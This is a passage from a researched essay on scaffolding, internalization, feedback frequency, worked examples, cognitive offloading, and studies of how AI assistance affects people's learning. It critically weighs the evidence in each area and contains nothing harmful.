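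Bruner later described scaffolding in terms close to Vygotsky's. In a passage that Maybin, Mercer and Stierer (1992) quote in *"Scaffolding" Learning in the Classroom*, he says the tutor serves the child as "a vicarious form of consciousness" until she can master her own action. On this reading, the child eventually takes over the tutor's part in the lesson. For example, a girl who at first needs someone to point at the half-pegs would later look for them herself.

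Several scholars think the match is poor. Vygotsky held that an operation changes its structure when it moves inward, but a scaffold suggests a building that goes up layer by layer to a plan the adult already has. Yrjö Engeström objected that the idea is "restricted to the acquisition of the given". His objection fits the pyramid task well, because the pyramid has exactly one solution. Roland Tharp and Ronald Gallimore complained that a scaffold varies only in quantity, in its height and how long it stays up, while teachers can choose among different kinds of help. They preferred the term "assisted performance". Barbara Rogoff proposed "apprenticeship", partly because children do much to arrange their own help and partly because in some societies children learn more from one another than from adults.

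Wood rejected the criticism that scaffolding makes the child passive. He argued that an observer watching only a perfectly contingent tutor could tell a quick pupil from a struggling one, because each pupil's progress determines the help the tutor gives. He accepted another criticism, that such tutoring is rare in everyday life, and remarked that a species that could learn only from near-perfect tutors would be too brittle to survive. If most children learn most things without contingent help, such help cannot be the general way children come to do alone what they first did with others.

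The replication therefore provides little evidence about Vygotsky's zone of proximal development. He made no claim about raising and lowering help after each move. He was also interested in slow changes, which a test given immediately after a lesson on the same puzzle measures poorly.

### Whether gradual withdrawal helps

Fading, the step-by-step withdrawal of support, is the part of scaffolding that bears most directly on internalization. Patricia Greenfield observed this in southern Mexico, where mothers were teaching their daughters to weave. As a girl gained experience, her mother guided her hands less and relied more on words. But a mother may withdraw help because her daughter has already learned, so fading may be a result of the learning rather than a cause.

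The best-known classroom method that includes fading is reciprocal teaching, which Annemarie Palincsar and Ann Brown developed for children with weak reading comprehension. Teacher and pupils take turns summarizing a passage, asking questions about it, clarifying it and predicting what comes next. The teacher models these steps at first, then gradually hands them over to the pupils. Pupils improved, and Stone notes that gains also appeared on standardized tests two or more months later, when the teacher's prompts were gone. That is a harder removal test than building the same pyramid again. But the pupils also had about 20 days of lessons in useful strategies, so the result does not show how much the gradual handover added.

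Software allows cleaner comparisons, because a program can withdraw its hints on a schedule or keep them on. *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (Belland, Walker, Kim and Lefler, 2017) pooled 144 experiments on programs that support students through open-ended problems. Students with this support scored on average 0.46 standard deviations higher than students without it. The benefit did not depend on whether the program changed its support over time, or on whether those changes followed the student's performance, a fixed schedule or the student's own choice.

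Those comparisons are mostly between experiments that also differ in subject, age and length. These differences could hide a modest advantage of fading, but the comparisons give no reason to expect a large one. The 2025 replication of the 1978 design doesn't suggest a large advantage either. The contingent tutors reduced their help as a child succeeded and the demonstrating tutors never did, yet both groups of children did equally well alone. Support has to end at some point if the learner is to manage without it, and help she no longer needs can hinder her, but whether it should end gradually is a separate question. To answer it, researchers would have to give two groups the same support, withdraw it step by step from one and all at once from the other, and test both some weeks later.

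## The dispute over internalization, 1985 to 1998

Wood's experiments measured what children could build once a tutor stopped helping, but they did not settle how to describe the change in a child who succeeded. Vygotsky called this kind of change internalization. By the early 1990s, several psychologists who otherwise followed him wanted to drop the word because they thought it treated knowledge as an object that a child carries across a boundary, from the outside world into her head. Others kept the word and tried to define it without assuming such a boundary.

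### The case against the word

James Wertsch, an American psychologist and a leading interpreter of Vygotsky, questioned in a 1993 commentary whether the concept of internalization was useful. *Furthering the Internalization Debate* (Arievitch and van der Veer, 1995) quotes his complaint that the concept usually presupposes a split between external and internal. He wrote that psychologists reject this split when it is stated openly, but that it still leads them down "blind alleys", such as the search for internal copies of external actions. For example, a psychologist who takes internalization literally might watch a mother remind her daughter to check a sum, and then look for a copy of the reminder in the daughter's head.

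Barbara Rogoff, who had proposed "apprenticeship" as a better metaphor than scaffolding, made the fullest case for an alternative. Rogoff (1995), in *Observing sociocultural activity on three planes*, objects that the boundary picture also requires skills to be stored. If a child stores a skill on Monday and uses it on Friday, something in her has to recognize the occasion, retrieve the skill and apply it. Doing so would take further skills, which the theory leaves unexplained. Rogoff compares learning to the growth of a child's leg, which past exercise strengthens without being stored in it as units.

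Rogoff's own term is *participatory appropriation*. People change by taking part in an activity, and the change prepares them for similar activities later. She argues that a person taking part in an activity is part of it, so there is no boundary between the two for knowledge to cross.

She and her colleagues studied this among Girl Scouts in Salt Lake City selling cookies to raise money. They followed two troops of 10- and 11-year-olds and organized the sale for one of them. The girls carried tape recorders, which was their own idea. Each girl took orders, delivered the cookies about a month later and collected the money.

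The girls had help from many sources. The order form had a colored column for each kind of cookie and a space for working out the price. A box cost $2.50, and some customers calculated aloud as they filled in the form, treating a box as a quarter of $10 instead of multiplying digit by digit. Some girls learned from their mothers or from more experienced scouts to put a rubber band around each order and label it with the address and the amount due. Mothers often handled the calculations at first, but many girls did more of them over the weeks of delivery. They also learned the routes and often directed their parents' driving.

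The study shows children becoming more capable without a lesson or a single tutor. But Rogoff reports no test with the form, the customers and the mothers removed, and no comparison with girls who sold nothing, so the study does not establish how much the girls could do without these supports. She might reply that a test is another activity. In her view, what people carry from one situation to another depends on how they relate the purposes of the two, and a girl may see no connection between doing a worksheet and selling door to door.

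The comparison with the leg concedes more to her opponents than it seems to. A child takes her leg wherever she goes. Likewise, a girl who has sold cookies for a month can work out a price that her inexperienced sister, holding the same form at the same door, cannot. Something about the first girl has lasted, even if "stored" is a poor word for it. Rogoff allows in a note that the storage metaphor may still be useful to researchers, provided that they remember it is a metaphor. (It is less obviously a metaphor for a language model, whose weights are a file.)

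The title of Martin Packer's chapter "Away from Internalization", in *Contexts for Learning* (Forman, Minick and Stone, 1993), makes his position clear. In *Schooling*, he also rejects as inadequate a compromise offered by Wertsch and a co-author, in which children actively construct knowledge within the confines of adult expertise. In the subtitle, he asks whether schooling is "domestication or ontological construction". "Ontological" concerns what something is, so the second option would mean that schooling affects what a child becomes as well as what she knows. The terms "internalization" and "construction of knowledge" don't draw attention to that possibility.

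### Mastery without appropriation

Wertsch distinguished two outcomes that are often lumped together as "internalization." *Mastery* is the ability to use a cultural tool, such as a number system, a map or an account of the past. He used *appropriation* to mean making that tool one's own.

His example comes from Estonia, which the Soviet Union occupied and annexed in 1940. Official Soviet history presented the union as Estonia's own choice. In research during the 1990s, Wertsch (2000) found that ethnic Estonians knew the official history but believed a version that sharply contradicted it. They had mastered the official account without appropriating it. Wertsch also cites North American studies that suggest a similar split between the history people know from school and the history they believe.

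Rogoff and Wertsch use "appropriation" to mean different things. For Rogoff, taking part in an activity is already appropriation. An Estonian pupil who recited the official history for years would therefore have appropriated a way of getting through a Soviet history lesson. In Wertsch's sense, she could have done this without appropriating the history at all.

Wertsch's distinction matters for coherence because a learner can carry out a routine without adopting its purpose. When a child checks her subtraction by adding and the check fails, she will redo the subtraction if she cares whether the answer is right, but she may alter the addition until it matches if she only wants credit for checking. Whenever her first answer is right, her written work is the same with either motive. Leont'ev's schoolchildren had a similar problem when they obeyed every rule of the color game but called tomatoes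 green because they were no longer attending to the question.

The purpose also determines which cases count as alike. A child who wants correct answers has a reason to look for a check when she moves on to division, while a child who has mastered only the adding does not. A transfer test could reveal this difference, but a child who is being watched may check just to please the examiner. Better evidence would come from times when checking takes effort and nobody will know whether she did it.

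Failing to appropriate something is not always a defect. The Estonians had good reason to withhold belief, and someone who gives the official answer in an examination and a different one at home may be following a consistent policy. But an observer who sees only the examination would wrongly predict what that person will say elsewhere.

### Internalization as transformation

Jeanette Lawrence and Jaan Valsiner agreed that the concept of internalization needed work. In 1993 they judged it "not sufficient for elaborated theoretical use", as quoted in *Internalization*, Zittoun and Gillespie's 2015 review of the debate. They proposed replacing the idea of transmission, in which a learner receives what others already have, with transformation. In *Conceptual roots of internalization*, they wrote that people take signs from the social world and construct their own subjective experience from them.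 In 1997 they added that people also put what they have made of these meanings back into the social world. For example, a scout might hear a customer treat a box as a quarter of $10, come to think of four boxes as a unit, and later explain this to a younger partner in her own words.

Treating learning as transformation rather than transmission changes more than the vocabulary. It means that differences between what the customer said and what the girl later says are normal rather than errors, and that two girls who heard the same customer may well end up with different methods. But the proposal would not satisfy Rogoff, who holds that importing something and then reshaping it is still importing, and Lawrence and Valsiner do write of material "imported from the social world".

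Aaro Toomela objected in 1996 that their account does not explain why people need a social environment to develop, or how a new kind of thinking arises. He proposed that internalization joins two ways of handling the same information, sensory thinking and language, into one new structure. On this view, people need a social environment because they acquire language from it.

Zittoun and Gillespie think Rogoff avoids the boundary problem only by ignoring one side of the boundary. A person can hear a song in her mind when nothing is playing. They argue that she has taken in a pattern of experience that the song once guided and she can now guide herself, rather than the song itself. Rogoff does treat remembering as an activity, but her main evidence is close observation of what people do together, which would not reveal a song someone is remembering in silence.

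### Galperin: from counting buttons to counting in the head

Arievitch and van der Veer accept that the spatial picture misleads people, but they think "appropriation" and "mastery" are too broad, because animals also learn to do things. They base their definition of internalization on the work of Piotr Galperin (1902–1988), a Soviet psychologist who shared many of Vygotsky's assumptions. By this definition, an action is internal if a person can perform it without the problem in front of her. Someone who stands in her living room and plans where to move the sofa is acting externally, even if she touches nothing. If she can plan the move from her office, the action has become internal. An air-traffic controller may become highly skilled and still need the display, so the skill is appropriated but not internalized.

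This definition does not assume a container inside the head. It is narrower than the definition that only requires a learner to manage without a support. A child who builds Wood's pyramid without her tutor meets the broader definition, but in Galperin's terms her action remains external as long as she needs the blocks. Arievitch and van der Veer also claim that only humans can act internally, which is their main reason for keeping a separate word. The definition would still hold if some animals turned out to have the same ability.

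Galperin thought that a mental action is a shortened and transformed version of an action with objects. *On Development of Mental Actions and Concepts* (Galperin, 2010), which presents texts from his archive, uses counting as one example. The child first needs an *orienting basis*, a grasp of what the action involves. For counting, she has to know the order of the number names, what to treat as one unit, and how each further unit makes the next number. A child who is unsure of the unit might count a row of shoes in pairs when the teacher wants single shoes.

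She then counts real objects, such as buttons. At first she moves each button aside, touches it and says its number. As she becomes fluent, she drops parts of this action in a regular order. She stops moving the buttons, later stops touching them, and finally counts "with eyes only".

In a lecture that Engeness (2021) translated in *The Process of Internalisation*, Galperin explains that the learner next stops handling the buttons and performs the action by talking it through to another person. For example, a teacher might put four buttons in a box, add three, close the lid, and have the child count on aloud, "five, six, seven". The listener matters because learners often say the right thing but skip steps when they act. Later the child goes through the same steps silently and reports the result of each one. In the last stage she gives only the final answer. Her inner words shrink until she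 notices nothing between question and answer. Some earlier psychologists had taken this for "pure thought".

Galperin warned that an action can shorten by itself, and the child may then perform the short form without understanding it and only in limited conditions. A girl who counts a neat row of buttons by running her eyes along it might miscount a scattered heap, because she never understood that touching each button kept track of which ones she had counted. Teachers therefore had to train children to shorten the action, so that they knew what each omitted step had done.

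He also admitted that a teacher loses control of an action once it becomes mental. He partly solved this by numbering the steps on the child's instruction card and having her announce the result of each one. The teacher could then tell which step had gone wrong, but not what the child had done within it. If she made a mistake, she went back to speaking aloud or working with the objects.

The teacher had to remove the card at the right time. Once a child rarely looked at it, the teacher turned it face down but let her turn it back if she forgot something. Galperin thought that a child with too much access would treat the card like an address book and not bother to remember its contents. He describes another problem in a different lecture, from Engeness's (2021) collection *P.Y. Galperin's Development of Human Mental Activity*. Third- and fourth-graders used a card to analyze old Russian churches.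 It listed several features for each part of the building, and the children could work through it but were helpless as soon as someone took it away. Galperin's remedy was to add a nearly empty diagram that gave only the order of analysis, from the foundation up to the roof and dome, then the doors and windows.

Drawing on Galperin's work, Arievitch and Stetsenko (2000) argue in *The Quality of Cultural Tools and Cognitive Development* that research on scaffolding has concentrated on how much help an adult gives and when, and has neglected the quality of the concepts and diagrams the child receives. The church lesson fits this argument but is weak evidence for it, because Galperin reports no scores in the lecture and no comparison with children who simply practiced longer with the original card.

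Galperin's stages raise a similar doubt. Teaching children through a fixed sequence can show that the sequence works, but not that every child has to follow it. Galperin himself said that the stages overlap and that experienced learners skip some of them.

### What observations could decide

None of the main parties defended the idea that an outer action moves inward as an exact copy, which the dropped steps in counting are evidence against. In a 2002 mailing-list message, *nonseparability between what and what?*, Michael Cole wrote that opponents of the word "internalization" were really driven by "the phantom of copy theories". Wertsch and Rogoff appeal to the same passage in Leontiev that Arievitch and van der Veer use to defend the term. In that passage, Leontiev says that internalization forms the inner plane rather than transferring an activity to one that already exists. When both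 sides accept this, their dispute over whether to call the process internalization is about terminology.

Galperin and Rogoff differ over what a learner takes with her when she leaves a situation. One could test this a month after the sale by giving the scouts a worksheet with the same prices and quantities, and a stall where they sell something else at a new price. If the girls have learned to calculate independently of the situation, as Galperin's final stage requires, they should do well on the worksheet. If what they carry over depends on a shared purpose, as Rogoff suggests, they should improve more at the stall, even though the numbers are new. A comparison group would practice the same arithmetic without selling anything.

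An experiment could also test Galperin's speech stage. Two groups of children would learn to add with buttons and get equal practice, but one would go straight from the buttons to silent work while the other first explained each step aloud. If both groups did equally well without the buttons, including on unfamiliar problems, speaking to a listener would not be a necessary step.

Another disagreement probably cannot be settled by a test, although it looks as if it could. Vygotsky's genetic law puts the social form of a function before the individual form. Rogoff rejects this order because she regards each act of participation as social and individual at once. If a researcher recorded the day on which a girl first worked out a price without her mother, Rogoff could accept the date. She would still say that the girl's earlier part in their joint calculations was already individual, because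 this follows from Rogoff's definition of participation.

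## Guidance that hinders capable learners, 1984 to 2025

American researchers studying how people learn movements worried about feedback much as Galperin had about instruction cards. An instructor who reports every miss may help a soldier shoot better today, but the soldier may come to rely on the reports and shoot badly without them.

Educational psychologists have described a different problem, in which guidance that helps beginners leaves more knowledgeable students worse off than less guidance would. A removal test can detect dependence, but to detect this harm a researcher also has to compare learners who started out knowing different amounts.

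### Feedback after every attempt

In 1984 Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter reviewed experiments on "knowledge of results", information about how close a movement came to its goal. During practice, more feedback and more precise feedback made people more accurate. But few experimenters had tested people later without feedback, and in those tests people who had practiced with less feedback did better. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite explain this *guidance hypothesis* in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, writing that feedback helps when learners use it to reduce error and harms learning when they rely on it.

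In *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, Schmidt and Shapiro (1988) point out a flaw in some of the early evidence. In two studies, everyone got feedback ten times, but the number of movements they practiced varied. Someone who got feedback on 10% of movements therefore practiced 100 times, while someone who got it on every movement practiced ten times. The extra practice alone could explain why people who got feedback less often did better.

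Schmidt and Shapiro had two groups of 16 students each practice a movement 102 times. The students moved a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, and tried to take exactly 550 milliseconds. One group was told its times after every movement, the other only after every third. The second group made larger errors during practice. Two days later, without feedback, it was slightly more accurate than the first, but the difference was not statistically significant.

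Delaying feedback had a larger effect. In another experiment, 72 students practiced a similar movement 140 times and saw their times on a graph after every 1, 5, 10 or 15 movements. All of them eventually got information on every movement. During practice, their average times missed the target by 22, 32, 48 and 52 milliseconds respectively. Two days later, without feedback, the order had reversed. The group averages now ranged from about 26 to 51 milliseconds, and the students who had waited for 15 results at a time were the most accurate. (One sentence in the Army report assigns those two figures the other way round, but its discussion and the later published graph agree that the 15-movement group did best.)

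The best-known comparison is by Carolee Winstein and Schmidt (1990). One group received feedback after every trial, while a "faded" group received it on half the trials, every time at first and then less and less often. *New Conceptualizations of Practice* (Schmidt and Bjork, 1992) reports that the groups performed about equally during practice, but the faded group did better in tests ten minutes and two days later, and its lead grew with the delay. The faded group also did better in an experiment where the later test included feedback on every trial, which made it in effect a return test. That result counts against the simplest explanation, that the group given constant feedback did badly only because the test lacked something it was used to. But the faded group also had half as much feedback, so the comparison cannot show whether withdrawing it gradually made any difference.

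These results would matter to anyone who judges a teaching method by watching people practice. Schmidt and Bjork point out that trainers see their trainees during the course but often never on the job. Trainees can be misled too. In one study of keyboard skills, people learned the least from the practice schedules they preferred.

Schmidt and Shapiro suspected that people who always get feedback never learn to notice their own errors. In the graph experiment, the groups differed in how far their average times drifted from the target, but not significantly in how consistent their times were. This would happen if everyone could repeat the movement but some could not tell when it had become too fast or too slow. In an earlier study, people who guessed their own errors during practice stayed accurate when feedback stopped, while people who had not guessed got worse. This seemed to confirm the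 idea, but the guessers had also kept guessing during the test. When Schmidt and Shapiro varied guessing in practice and in the test separately, neither had a significant effect ten minutes after practice, although they report some support for the idea from their experiments as a whole.

### Weaker evidence than the textbooks suggest

The guidance hypothesis became a standard principle in textbooks on motor learning, but many experiments do not fit it. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) list studies in which full feedback did not impair learning, including Winstein and Schmidt's own first experiment. *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning* (Wulf, Shea and Matschiner, 1998) reports the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, in people learning slalom-type movements on a ski simulator. Perhaps people need feedback for longer when a skill is complex, but if the hypothesis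 does not apply to complex skills, it leaves out much of what teachers and trainers care about.

The pooled experiments don't support the principle that less frequent feedback improves learning. In *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021) combined 61 papers with 2,228 participants and found no significant effect on performance during practice, soon afterwards or after a delay. They also judged that most of the studies were far too small.

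A preregistered analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, covered 37 studies with 1,145 people. Reduced feedback gave an advantage of 0.06 standard deviations in immediate tests and 0.21 in delayed ones. Under the hypothesis, the advantage should grow with delay, but the difference of 0.15 was not significant (p = .47). This implies a standard error of about 0.2, so the data are compatible with anything from no growth to growth of half a standard deviation. Constant feedback may well create dependence in some tasks, but these experiments cannot show which tasks or how much.

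### When help for beginners hinders others

In *The expertise reversal effect*, Sweller, Ayres and colleagues (2003) reviewed teaching techniques that work very well with inexperienced learners but "can lose their effectiveness and even have negative consequences" with more experienced ones. They named this pattern the *expertise reversal effect*. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that "expertise" here means only narrow knowledge of the task, so a student who has already met Ohm's law can count as an expert on simple circuits.

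Losing effectiveness and doing harm are different outcomes. In a 2001 study, trade apprentices learning about relay circuits at first gained more from studying solved examples than from solving problems, but this advantage disappeared as they learned more. On that evidence the examples had become redundant. To show that they had become harmful, apprentices would have to learn less with them than without them. (Some language models likewise do worse when a developer restores a prompt they no longer need.)

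The proposed explanation comes from cognitive load theory, which starts from the fact that people can keep only a few things in mind at once. In one problem from an experiment at Arizona State University, a 20-ohm aquarium pump and a 40-ohm light are wired in parallel to a 5-volt battery, and the student has to find the total resistance. The lesson divides the solution into three steps: find the current through each device, add the currents, and divide the voltage by the total current.

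A beginner who has to find these steps alone may have no attention left for learning why they work. A written solution, called a *worked example*, spares her the search. Another student might know the shortcut of multiplying the two resistances and dividing by their sum. She gets 800 ÷ 60, or about 13.3 ohms, and then reads a solution about currents that ends with the same number. She has to work out whether the two methods agree and why, which takes up working memory she could have used to learn something new. The written solution is difficult to ignore if the lesson keeps putting it in front of her.

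*Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment* (Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment with 185 engineering students. The researchers tested the students on circuits, divided them into groups with low and high prior knowledge, and randomly assigned each student to one of three versions of a computer lesson. One version showed a worked example before each similar problem, another put the problem before the example, and the third used examples with more and more steps missing. Each version had eight items and left 12 steps for the student to solve. A later test on paper included problems like those in the lesson and others that needed a different solution.

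On average, the three versions worked equally well. But students with low prior knowledge benefited most from seeing the example first, while those with high prior knowledge benefited most from trying the problem first.

The result supports a reversal but is weak evidence for the explanation. Knowledgeable students saw worked examples in both paired versions, so the amount of redundant guidance was about the same and only its position changed. An example may be less of a burden after an attempt, when the student can use it to check her answer, but that is an additional assumption.

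Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod published a meta-analysis of the effect in 2025, pooling 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 learners in total. Pooling is valuable here because the average study had only about 100 learners. A study that divides 100 people evenly between two levels of knowledge and two kinds of teaching has 25 in each group, so it can easily miss real harm to knowledgeable learners or find harm where there is none. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a post for teachers, uses the meta-analysis to argue that experts and novices need different teaching.

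### Worked examples that fade

If beginners need worked examples and more advanced students need problems, a lesson can start with examples and move to problems. In *backward fading*, the student first studies a complete solution. The next example omits the last step, the one after omits the last two, and so on until she solves a whole problem. The table applies this to the aquarium, although a real lesson would change the story and the numbers each time.

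| Step | Complete example | Last step missing | Last two steps missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current through each device | 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 A; 5 ÷ 40 = 0.125 A | 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 A; 5 ÷ 40 = 0.125 A | 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 A; 5 ÷ 40 = 0.125 A |
| Total current | 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375 A | 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375 A | Student solves |
| Total resistance | 5 ÷ 0.375 = 13.3 ohms | Student solves | Student solves |

Omitting the last step first means that the student begins with the step she is best prepared for. In the third column, she has to see for herself that she should add the currents. In the Arizona lesson, the computer showed the correct result after one attempt at each missing step, so an early mistake did not spoil the rest of the solution.

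Earlier studies in probability and statistics had found signs that backward fading helps. Reisslein and colleagues expected it to do better than complete examples followed by problems, but it did not. One possible reason is that the lesson removed solution steps on a fixed schedule. A student who already understood parallel circuits still had to start with a complete solution, and a student who was lost after the second example still got the third. A short pretest could decide where each student starts. Researchers should compare this approach with a fixed schedule before schools adopt it, because contingent tutoring also sounded sensible but failed in the large replication with three-year-olds.

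### Is working memory the reason?

Motivation could produce the same reversal. Learning and the Brain draws on self-determination theory, which holds that students are more motivated when they feel autonomous, competent and connected to others. A teacher's help may make a student who knows nothing about the Spanish Civil War feel more competent, but it may make a student who already knows a lot feel less autonomous. The knowledgeable student might then put in less effort and learn less, even if the guidance didn't burden her working memory.

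One could separate these explanations by pairing knowledgeable students, letting one in each pair choose when to open a worked solution, and showing the other the same solution at the same moment. If autonomy is the reason, the students who choose should learn more than their partners. If the redundant text itself is the problem, both should learn less than students who never see it, and by the same amount. *Autonomy support and reduced feedback frequency have trivial effects on learning* reports a golf-putting experiment that varied both factors. Its result is a reason to doubt that a little more choice does much for learning, although putting is not much like reading a redundant solution.

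A knowledgeable student may also learn less from examples because reading them is poor practice for her. In an experiment that Schmidt and Bjork describe, people learned the names of faces in photographs. They later recalled 66% of the names they had seen once and then tried to recall four times at growing intervals, but 58% of those they had seen five times. A student who already knows how to solve a circuit might likewise gain more from recalling the method than from reading it again. This could explain the Arizona result even though every group solved 12 steps, because students who saw the example first could imitate a solution they had just read, while those who began with the problem had to recall one. A beginner has nothing to recall yet, so she needs the example first. On this account, the example hinders the knowledgeable student only because it comes too early and takes the place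 of better practice.

Measuring cognitive load directly would help decide between these explanations, but it is difficult. Researchers often ask students to rate their mental effort after a task. A high rating could mean that a student struggled to reconcile two solutions, or that she was thinking hard about why currents add, which is what the teacher wants. A bored student might report little effort even though the text was confusing. Researchers also have students press a key whenever they hear a tone, assuming that slower responses mean a fuller working memory. But slow responses also cannot show whether the effort went into the circuit or the redundant text. If researchers instead infer a heavy load from poor learning, they cannot then use that load to explain the poor learning.

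## When people internalize an aid and when they keep using it, 1995 to 2026

In the experiments on feedback and worked examples, an instructor decided how much help people got and when it stopped. Outside lessons, people mostly choose their own aids, and often nobody takes them away. Some people learn to manage without the aids anyway, while others keep using the same one for years.

### Calculating on an imagined abacus

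The Japanese abacus has a column of beads for each digit. One bead in each column counts as five, and the other four count as one each. A child adding 4 to 3 has only one single bead left to push up. Since 4 is 5 − 1, she brings in the five-bead and takes one single bead away, and the column shows 7. Children in several Asian countries practice these movements on a real abacus and then learn to make them on an imagined one. *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format* (Barner, Alvarez and colleagues, 2016) reports that users of this *mental abacus* have won international calculation contests at age ten.

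In Galperin's terms the action has become internal, since the child no longer needs the beads in front of her. Researchers study its inner form by giving people a second task while they calculate. Untrained college students get much worse at arithmetic when they have to speak at the same time, which suggests that they calculate partly in words. Abacus users can talk and still calculate quickly, but a second task for the hands disrupts them much more. Michael Frank and David Barner tested children in India for *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus* (2012) and concluded that the children hold the abacus in visual working memory as a series of columns. Users can manage only three or four columns at a time, roughly the number of separate objects people can keep in mind visually.

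Abacus users learn the outer method first, and their inner method still depends on columns and hand movements. Leont'ev had no such evidence and could only assume that the inner methods of the adults he studied had begun as outer ones. The operation seems to keep more of its structure than Vygotsky's theory would suggest, although the imagined abacus is not a full copy, since it has room for only three or four digits.

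Learning to use a mental abacus takes a long time. Barner and colleagues followed 204 children at a school for low-income families in Vadodara, India, for three years. They randomly assigned about half to three hours a week of abacus lessons, mostly on a physical abacus in the first year and more on an imagined one later. The other children spent that time on extra lessons from ordinary mathematics textbooks. After more than 100 hours of instruction, the abacus group was 0.60 standard deviations ahead on the researchers' own arithmetic test, and 0.24 and 0.13 ahead on two standardized tests.

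The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the abacus group happened to be ahead on two of the four mathematics tests before the lessons began. Its lead began to grow in the first year, when the children had barely practiced with the imagined abacus, so some of the gain must have come from handling real beads. Children who started with a better memory for locations gained more than the control group, while those with a weaker one did about as well as they would have with the textbooks. Three years of picturing beads did not lastingly improve the children's spatial memory in general.

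### Why people keep using an aid

*Cognitive Offloading* (2016), by Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, reviews research on *offloading*, which means using an outside aid to reduce one's mental work. Examples include setting a phone reminder and tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. Risko and Gilbert argue that people decide whether to offload by weighing the effort of doing the work mentally, their confidence that they can do it, and how easily they can reach the aid. That confidence can be misplaced, and someone who underrates their memory will write everything down and never find out that they could have remembered it.

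Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, varied how quickly students could consult an aid. The 172 students copied patterns of 12 pictures on a tablet that showed either the model or the copy, never both. They could memorize several pictures at each look or keep going back to the model. Half of them had to wait two seconds each time they opened the model. These students opened it 2.3 times per pattern on average, compared with 3.6 times for those with instant access. The students with instant access finished each pattern about six seconds faster, not counting the waits. In a surprise test at the end, they put 5.9 of the 12 pictures in the right place, compared with 7.1 for the students who had to wait.

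In another experiment, the researchers told half of the students that a memory test would follow. They also made some students copy only one picture per look, which forced them to rely on the model as much as possible.

| Looking at the model | Memory test | Seconds per pattern | Pictures later placed correctly, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the student chose | Surprise | 42.6 | 4.7 |
| As the student chose | Announced | 45.4 | 5.2 |
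| One picture per look | Surprise | 35.4 | 1.8 |
| One picture per look | Announced | 45.4 | 4.2 |

Among students who had to copy one picture at a time, the warning more than doubled the number they remembered. Warned students also took ten seconds longer over each pattern, presumably because they were memorizing it. People can therefore use an aid heavily and still learn, if they want to learn and are willing to spend the time. The warning made no significant difference for students who could choose how often to look. It did make a significant difference in a similar experiment with eight pictures, where warned students looked less often and remembered about one more picture. The effect is therefore less reliable for people who control their own access. All these students took the memory test in the same session, and they were remembering pictures rather than learning a skill.

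Reminders and navigation systems seem to have similar drawbacks. In *Cognitive Offloading Impairs Memory Accuracy in an Intention Offloading Task*, Meyerhoff had 384 people remember to move certain images to a different place, and found that offloading these intentions made their memory for them less accurate. Grinschgl and colleagues mention evidence that people are worse at recognizing scenes after using a navigation system. Whether such losses matter depends on what the person wanted. Someone who sets a reminder to take out the garbage has little use for a better memory of the task. Offloading also frees attention for other work, as Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2023) found when they gave people a second task alongside the copying task. But an aid may also take over the work a student was supposed to learn from.

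### Taking AI assistance away

Several research teams have given people an AI assistant and then tested them without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey, who had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the fall of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practiced with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, and some without AI.

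KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test without it. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems and did no better or worse on the test than those without AI. The restrictions removed the harm, but these students apparently learned no more from all their extra practice than students who worked alone. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that students who used AI were also too optimistic about how much they had learned.

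Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested programmers who were learning to use an unfamiliar software library. They gave 52 people up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks, let half use an AI assistant, and then quizzed everyone without it. According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. People without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. The assistant did not make people significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. With 26 people in each group, the true effect on quiz scores could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

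Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
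| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The two people with the highest average had the assistant write their code and then asked how it worked, so having code written did not always mean learning little. But two is a very small number, and people were not randomly assigned to these styles. The seven who asked about concepts may have been the ones who would have learned most anyway, yet they scored about the same as people with no assistant.

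*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 people in total. In the first, adults recruited online solved 12 fraction problems, and some of the adults had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and the control group 74%. The AI group also skipped 20% and the control group 11%, although wrong answers carried no penalty.

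Part of that gap came from how the researchers excluded people. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could meet the second requirement by copying answers. This removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only six of 191 from the AI group, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. In a second trial, with 585 people after exclusions, the researchers screened everyone with a pretest before introducing the AI. The gap shrank to six points, 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In a third trial, on reading comprehension, the gap was wider, 76% against 89%, and there was more skipping.

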